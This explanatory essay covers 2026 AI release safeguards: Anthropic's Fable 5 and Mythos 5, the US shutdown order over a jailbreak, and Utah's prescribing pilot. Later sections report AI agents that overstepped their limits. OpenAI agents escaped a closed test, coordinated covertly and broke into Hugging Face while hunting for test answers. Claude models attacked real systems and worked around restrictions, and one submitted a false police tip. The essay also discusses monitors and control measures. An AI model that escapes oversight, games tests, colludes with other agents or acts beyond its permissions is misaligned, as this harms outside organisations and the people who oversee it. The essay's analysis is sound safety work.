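In April 2026, Anthropic was unwilling to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one later test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Anthropic gave the preview only to organisations that defend or run critical software, through Project Glasswing. It said that broader access would depend on whether it could build strong enough safeguards.

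The programme began with about 50 organisations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic expanded it in early June to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. The two had the same weights and differed only in their safeguards.

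When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. The same happened when someone seemed to be using Fable's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic said in its launch post that this affected under 5 per cent of sessions. Glasswing partners got the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to lift only the biology safeguards for a small number of biologists, so that each group could use only the hazardous capability its work required. It also began keeping all traffic with these models for 30 days, to help it spot attacks spread over many requests.

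The model behind Fable 5 was, if anything, slightly stronger than the one Anthropic had withheld in April. Anthropic released it because the company thought its safeguards had improved. Outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards across a whole subject, and had not found one, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such techniques, and aims to make them slow and costly enough for its staff to catch them before anyone uses them widely.

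Anthropic was less confident in its judgement about biology. In its *System Card* (2026) for the June models, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. As the model came closer to the threshold, Anthropic had to rely more on its filters.

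A US government order took both models offline later in June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, and brought Mythos 5 back for a set of American organisations. Access then widened again:

| 2026 | Open to everyone | Open to vetted organisations |
|---|---|---|
| April | No Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview, for about 50 Glasswing partners |
| Early June | No Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview, for about 200 partners |
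| 9 June | Fable 5, with broad blocks on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners |
| August | Fable 5, with far fewer blocks on biology | Mythos 5, for approved organisations |
| September | Fable 5.1, which may look for flaws in source code | Mythos 5.1, at first for a set of US organisations |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, for organisations that pass a cybersecurity or life-sciences check |

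By November, organisations could apply for access instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites those doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Since September, business customers have also been able to use Mythos indirectly through a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review.

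Anthropic could reverse each of these steps because it kept the weights. It could restore a filter or end a customer's exemption much more easily than Jeppson could have returned to the bomb bay after the climb.

### The pressure to loosen

The blocks on Fable 5 irritated customers from the start. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It still barred work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as some virology and toxicology. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in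 September.

Filters are easy to weaken for the same reason that the 1950s practice of keeping bombs and cores apart was easy to weaken. Customers can complain when a filter blocks them, but nobody can count the attacks it prevented.

But a filter can become more accurate without becoming weaker, which is harder to do with a rule about storing cores. Suppose classifiers intervene in 50,000 sessions, of which 100 are real attempts at misuse. Anthropic could drop 85 per cent of the interventions and still stop all 100 attempts, or none of them. The 85 per cent cut is evidence that customers are happier, but outsiders can't judge safety without also knowing how many real attempts the new filter lets through.

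Anthropic relaxed its restrictions only in part. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models says that Fable 5.1's stronger cyber capabilities led the company to keep a wider safety margin, which still blocks some harmless work. Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but it was more likely to block a request than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

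A much smaller case ties wider use more directly to experience. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

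In the first stage, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient gets it, which acts as an interlock. After the hundredth patient, the physician can catch a mistake only once it has happened. Utah can accept this because a wrong acne cream usually does limited harm and the patient can stop using it.

If physicians find no serious error in the pilot's first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. The weekly sample that follows is better at finding repeated mistakes than rare ones. If physicians checked a tenth of prescriptions, they would have a 10 per cent chance of seeing a mistake that occurred once, but an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance of a mistake that occurred 20 times.

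Moving to the next stage should depend on the AI's performance as well as the number of patients. If the AI advanced after 100 patients regardless of how many prescriptions the physician had corrected, the stages would be only a timetable. The reviews are useful evidence if someone is prepared to hold the system back when they show poor performance.

The crew armed Little Boy in stages as the flight progressed. Once the Enola Gay had passed Saipan, an accidental explosion would kill fewer people, but the crew had learned nothing new about whether the bomb was reliable. They had one bomb and would use it once, so they could not start with 100 supervised attempts. An AI model can run millions of times, and its developer can learn from each use and change the safeguards.

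Staged release works best for survivable errors that happen often enough to count. Fable's users can reveal within weeks whether the biology filter blocks too many medical questions. A year without a biological attack would tell a developer much less about whether the filter stops terrorists, just as 32 weapon accidents without a nuclear explosion did little to show whether the weapons met Walske's one-in-a-million limit. For the worst harms, a developer has to rely mainly on tests before release, and these tests can themselves cause harm if a model acts outside the limits its testers set.

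### Who judges the developers

In Utah, the state approved the pilot of a private company's system, whereas frontier developers mostly judge their own models. They choose the thresholds, run most of the tests, interpret the results and can revise the policy, while competing to release the model.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from the time of the Opus 4 release, gave a specific example of this criticism. In 2023, Anthropic had promised that before training any ASL-3 model, it would define the next level, ASL-4, including the "warning sign" tests that would show when a model was getting close. By May 2025, its policy had general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. Anthropic had also issued a new version of the policy on 14 May, eight days before it first used ASL-3. Even if each change was sensible, a limit restrains a company less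 when the company can change it just before a launch.

Anthropic replied that it cannot change the policy casually. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The company also argues that a policy for such a new technology has to change as people learn more. Fixed rules can become outdated, and the early thresholds were too ambiguous. But everyone in this process belongs to Anthropic or to a body that Anthropic created. The arrangement resembles that of the late 1950s, when military officers replaced the civilian custodians of nuclear weapons and separate custody became mostly a formality.

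Outsiders now do some of the work, which is a better answer to the charge that companies judge their own tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4. It also tested the Mythos models in 2026, and its findings on how far they could automate AI research were consistent with Anthropic's. Anthropic has also published conclusions unfavourable to itself. In September 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", after incidents during cybersecurity testing.

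Anthropic released the new models anyway, which may have been reasonable at that level of risk. But the episode shows how limited the role of outside evaluators is. Anthropic still ran most of the tests itself, and METR could inform the release decision but not veto it. Similarly, the Pentagon responded decisively to Sandia's warnings about a missile on alert bombers only after Congress and the press took an interest.

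New laws have made some formerly voluntary safety promises enforceable. California, for example, can fine a large developer that violates its own published safety framework. The developer still writes the framework and can set its thresholds.

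## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic made the final decision to release Claude Fable 5, but the US government overruled it three days later. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. This is the clearest case so far of a government forcing a company to switch off a frontier model that the public was already using.

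### From warning to shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software flaws that the filters should have blocked, and they told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the issue on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

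At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that at 1 pm Eastern Time they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat". Anthropic left the models running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

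According to several accounts, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. If the company's source is right, that deadline passed at about 2:30 pm, almost three hours before there was a written order. Anthropic did not comply with the earlier request, but it did comply a little over four and a half hours after the letter, which threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

That is fast for a government but would be slow if someone were already using the model in an attack. Anthropic could probably have cut off a single attacker's account much sooner. An order to withdraw a whole model is better suited to a weakness that anyone might exploit than to an attack in progress.

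### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting hold of the models. The letter was not based on the Amazon finding. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that the letter gave no specific details. The company had inferred the connection with the jailbreak from conversations with officials and from a report that it believed had prompted the order.

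The White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic may have offered to work on the problem while declining to take the model down in the meantime.

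Anthropic also disputed that the finding was serious. It said that the flaws were few, minor and already known, and that a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It later tested other models on the same material, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

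Anthropic had much to gain from this conclusion, but outside experts broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders ask every day. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter against the order within two days, and nearly 150 soon had, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

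The comparison with other models shows that Amazon's technique had not released anything unusually dangerous, but not that Fable 5's filters would hold against a better technique. The UK AI Security Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak was more worrying on that point. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes an institute staff member as saying that the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of harmful activity. Officials therefore had reason to worry about the filters, even though the finding that alarmed them was weak evidence of a problem.

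Amazon's finding also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model already came without the cybersecurity filters, so a way around them made no difference to its users. An earlier dispute is a more likely reason. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Jassy's call may have prompted a measure that some officials already wanted.

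Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the launch. Another source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had given notice several times and nobody had objected. No law required approval, and a presidential order of 2 June had called only for a voluntary system of early government access to new models, so the two sides had no agreed definition of permission.

It is also unclear how carefully the government assessed the risk before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him, he said this work was the responsibility of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments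 had not conducted a review, and said the rules did not require one. The letter came only about a day after Jassy's call, so any evaluation of Amazon's finding itself must have been quick, though CAISI may have drawn on earlier tests.

### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

The group of people affected grew at each step from the regulation to the shutdown:

| Step | Who it covered |
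|---|---|
| The regulation that Lutnick cited | Military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela |
| Lutnick's letter | Every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees |
| Anthropic's shutdown | Every user, including Americans |

The last step resulted from Anthropic's approach to privacy. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that the company did not collect its users' nationality, so it could not apply the narrower restriction the government demanded. Nationality records might not have been enough. Many people use the models through other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the restriction could also cover requests that such software sends automatically on behalf of foreign staff.

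The shutdown's breadth may have been deliberate. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would mean taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. His reply fits with what officials had asked for earlier in the day. If the account is right, Lutnick intended the shutdown and used the rule about foreigners as the legal means to achieve it. Americans who lost access had good reason to be confused, since the letter did not forbid them to use the models.

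The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could keep researchers away from the model whose safeguards the government wanted them to improve. Lutnick exempted the foreign staff two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5.

### What customers lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company's other models stayed online, so most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, though switching took businesses some work. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that might call a disabled model, including tools that switched to the newest model automatically, and to check whether contracts or industry rules required them to test a replacement before using it.

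Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that the company argued each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to stay in business. This is hard to accept without knowing how Legion had built its product around the model, since the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days.

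British politicians who argued that Britain depended too heavily on American technology said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access overnight. Neither SiliconANGLE nor *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) names a hospital or describes harm to a patient. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

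The order most clearly hurt people who defend computer systems. Mythos 5's users had been finding and repairing flaws in important software, and they lost the tool for at least two weeks, while attackers could still use other models. Switching off Mythos 5 therefore created its own security risk, which officials had to weigh against the risk of leaving it on.

### What changed before the models came back

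Parsons carried a written procedure for making Little Boy safe again if the Enola Gay had to land, but Lutnick's letter did not set out what Anthropic had to fix to have the restrictions on its models lifted. They applied "until further notice", though the company could apply for licences. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use and who would decide, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

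Anthropic's senior technical staff had reached Washington by 14 June, but the talks were at an impasse two days later. The official who spoke to Axios said the company at first wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The heads of several agencies then gradually gave their approval.

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, came back first because the government could choose who used it. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, but at first kept Mythos 5 limited to a set of US organisations.

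The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests. If those tests were right, the new classifier fixed the problem that had alarmed officials but probably did little to reduce the danger.

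Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of a government assessment, and it seems at odds with the official's account of CAISI rejecting the first fixes. CAISI could have thought the filters strong overall and still wanted this particular gap fixed. But if the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency shutdown was weaker than Lutnick implied in his letter.

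Anthropic also made promises about the future. It agreed to look for security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards for current and later models. It offered officials earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on four questions:

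- How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first question. An agreed scale would have made clear which facts the two sides needed to check, but it would not have settled the dispute on 12 June, because the government believed the jailbreak was serious.

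The improved relationship may have mattered as much as the classifier. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official had complained that Anthropic "took the wrong fork" at every turn, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough. By September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said the government trusted the company because it had "done what we asked".

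### Export law and a model that never left the country

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department had often sent such letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had never before used one to keep a product from every foreign national in the world.

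Just Security identified two other weaknesses. The government had not published the order or its reasons, so outsiders could not tell why it had singled out Anthropic or whether it would also restrict other companies' models. The order also reversed the administration's policy. In May 2025 the department had announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on AI exports, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation.

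Just Security wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter showed that Lutnick had relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in named countries and on a law allowing temporary controls on emerging technologies. A more basic problem is that both concern exports, and it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything.

Export law also covers some transfers inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, the model's answers, or any use of the model. The weights fit the rule best, but ordinary users never receive them. Some answers might count as controlled technical information, but this would not obviously justify banning every answer.

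That leaves use of the model, but the government's own record indicates that export controls do not cover use alone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not controlled unless the user also receives the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

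The government could reply that remote use reveals more about a model than it seems to, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

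Rozenshtein still called the legal framework "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock has the stronger case, at least for the ban on ordinary users, because the government would have had to persuade a court to abandon a distinction its own agency had drawn for years. No court decided the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that Legion dropped its suit after access returned.

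The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, also examined the letter that ended the controls. Its paper *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### Why the order worked

Anthropic's staff turned off Fable 5 while the company publicly maintained that the order was a mistake. Nobody in the government could turn it off, because Anthropic controlled the service. The company had strong reasons to obey. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, it faced criminal penalties for disobeying, and it had argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process.

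The same letter would have had little effect on an open-weight model. The security specialists who wrote to Lutnick listed Kimi, an openly released Chinese model, among the models with abilities similar to those described in Amazon's report. Kimi remained available throughout the shutdown.

Hosted American models are easier to restrain, sometimes without an order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary system. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI complied with a government request to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners.

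## AI incidents during testing, before release

The June order to Anthropic and the later request to OpenAI both restricted who could use models that the companies were ready to release. Neither would have prevented the most serious AI incident of July 2026, which happened during testing. OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

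### From the first warning to the shutdown

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to find the limit of its models' abilities, so it ran them without the filters that apply to customers. Isolation from the internet was meant to make this safe.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to training runs in May. OpenAI was running many agents at once, each a copy of a model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer. It intended many of them to work separately and offline. On 12 May, one left a message where others could read it, and on 26 May one reached the internet.

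A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. The company's next security problem came on 4 July, when heavy use by agents crashed an internal service. The leaders who handled it did not know that the agents had been exchanging messages. Staff closed the gaps they knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted the cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

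| 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| 4 to 8 July | Agents crash an internal service, and staff rebuild it | OpenAI's security staff, who miss the wider problem |
| From 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, though nobody knows who is responsible |
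| 19 July | Agents take control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI's monitoring system |
| 20 July | Investigators connect the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign lasted about four and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 recorded actions. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and 54 days after one of its agents had first reached the internet.

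By then, Hugging Face had reported an unknown attacker to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

### The damage

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached some of the company's internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the affected computers and replace the credentials. OpenAI later added that agents had run code on dozens of servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

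Other companies were affected too. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to use commercial AI models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked the work because it involved large amounts of real attack code. The models carrying out the attack were running without those safeguards. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves.

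### Why the agents kept going

The agents were looking for answers to the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already found the required answers by cheating, but they had read that the test also checked how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the days of further intrusion could not have improved their scores.

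Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". Permissive action links guard against a similar failure in people, because a weapon cannot be armed without the correct code, even if a colleague orders it.

OpenAI had monitoring software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because staff improved the monitors using what they learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions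 and software.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, which amounts to safing the model. It paused reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its full account on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

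The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Thirty minutes may still be too long, because agents working at the average rate of the July intrusion would take about 80 actions in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

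### Similar incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some relevant ones. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

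In these cases, the outside company that built the tests had left internet access on by mistake, so Claude did not have to break out of anything. The instructions falsely described the test as a simulation without internet access, which partly excuses Claude's actions. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. In the model's favour, Anthropic points out that Claude kept to its assigned exercises, never tried to hide its actions and sometimes tried to stop.

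The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests of Mythos 5, as it usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer routinely allows internet access in such tests.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

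On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form, run commands on a server and reached data that required payment or an access token. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company told the agencies involved and briefed the White House.

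On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model already on sale, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

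Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Detecting and reporting the false tip took 81 days. The spam filter kept the tip from wasting police time, but Anthropic had no control over the filter and could not have counted on it.

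Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had minimal real-world effects. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

### Why release is too late for some harms

Jeppson could check Little Boy's circuits with the green safety plugs in, but researchers can't measure how well a model hacks without letting it hack something.

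The bomb and the models also had the most safeguards at different stages. Little Boy had the most at take-off and lost them in stages as it moved away from Tinian. The models in the cybersecurity tests ran with fewer safeguards than customers' versions, because filters would have hidden the abilities that the testers wanted to measure. This is a good reason to remove the filters, but it means that a model has the fewest safeguards during testing, before its developer knows much about it.

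A check before public release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI's prototype would not have had such a check, since the company had no plans to release it. Haiku 4.5 had already passed its release checks when it sent the false tip. Thresholds for help with biological weapons would not have caught the problem either, because any model that can fill in a web form could have sent it.

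Release checks still matter for other harms. While only its own staff use a model, a developer can stop every copy and chooses how many to run. After release, millions of people can try to misuse the model. But some protections need to be in place before a model first takes actions on a computer, especially if that computer can reach the internet.

### The test environment as an interlock

A closed test environment can provide this earlier protection. It works as an interlock, letting a model act without its actions reaching real systems. On this view, the comparison with Little Boy still holds, but connecting the model to the outside world is more like arming the bomb than releasing the model is.

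In the summer's incidents, then, an interlock failed or testers had not used one. OpenAI's models got past theirs, Anthropic's outside partner left one open by mistake, and the UK institute had chosen to allow internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment, when it needed several. At Goldsboro, too, a single switch in the end kept a bomb from exploding.

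Both companies responded by restoring separation and adding barriers. Anthropic paused its outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It restarted them with software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It has asked outside testers to follow several rules as well:

- Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify the isolation before each evaluation.
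- Instructions should tell the model what it must not do, instead of merely claiming that it has no internet access.
- Testers should confirm that each task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible one often look for other routes.
- A monitor should end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

The first rule resembles Parsons's first check, which was on the green plugs. It would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic's partner, where the barrier's only fault was that someone had left it open.

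It would have done less against OpenAI's prototype, whose test environment had no direct internet connection. Staff rebuilt the service that agents had misused, but the agents had found new ways out by the day OpenAI lists the repairs as complete. The barriers may not be independent either, because a model that ignores a written instruction may also try to break out of its isolation. A monitor that can stop the run from outside is more useful in that case, provided the model cannot tamper with it.

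A completely isolated test also reveals less about how an agent will behave on real websites, so researchers have a reason to reconnect it. Anthropic allows outside testers to use the internet in some cases, and says it will work with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. The Pentagon gradually stopped keeping bombs and cores apart because separation reduced readiness. AI companies could face similar pressure from staff who want more realistic tests.

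### Rules for internal use

Company policies offered only partial protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capability, so a dangerous model below that level could have fewer safeguards inside the company than after release. OpenAI's new monitoring rules narrow this gap, but both they and Anthropic's rules for outside testers came from the companies themselves, not a regulator.

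California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies before release. It requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office. But the Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to the companies, the Hugging Face intrusion fell far below this threshold.

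Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted more direct control over such systems. Two days after OpenAI's admission, they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the intrusion as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

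## Kill-switch bills and the practical obstacles to shutting an AI down

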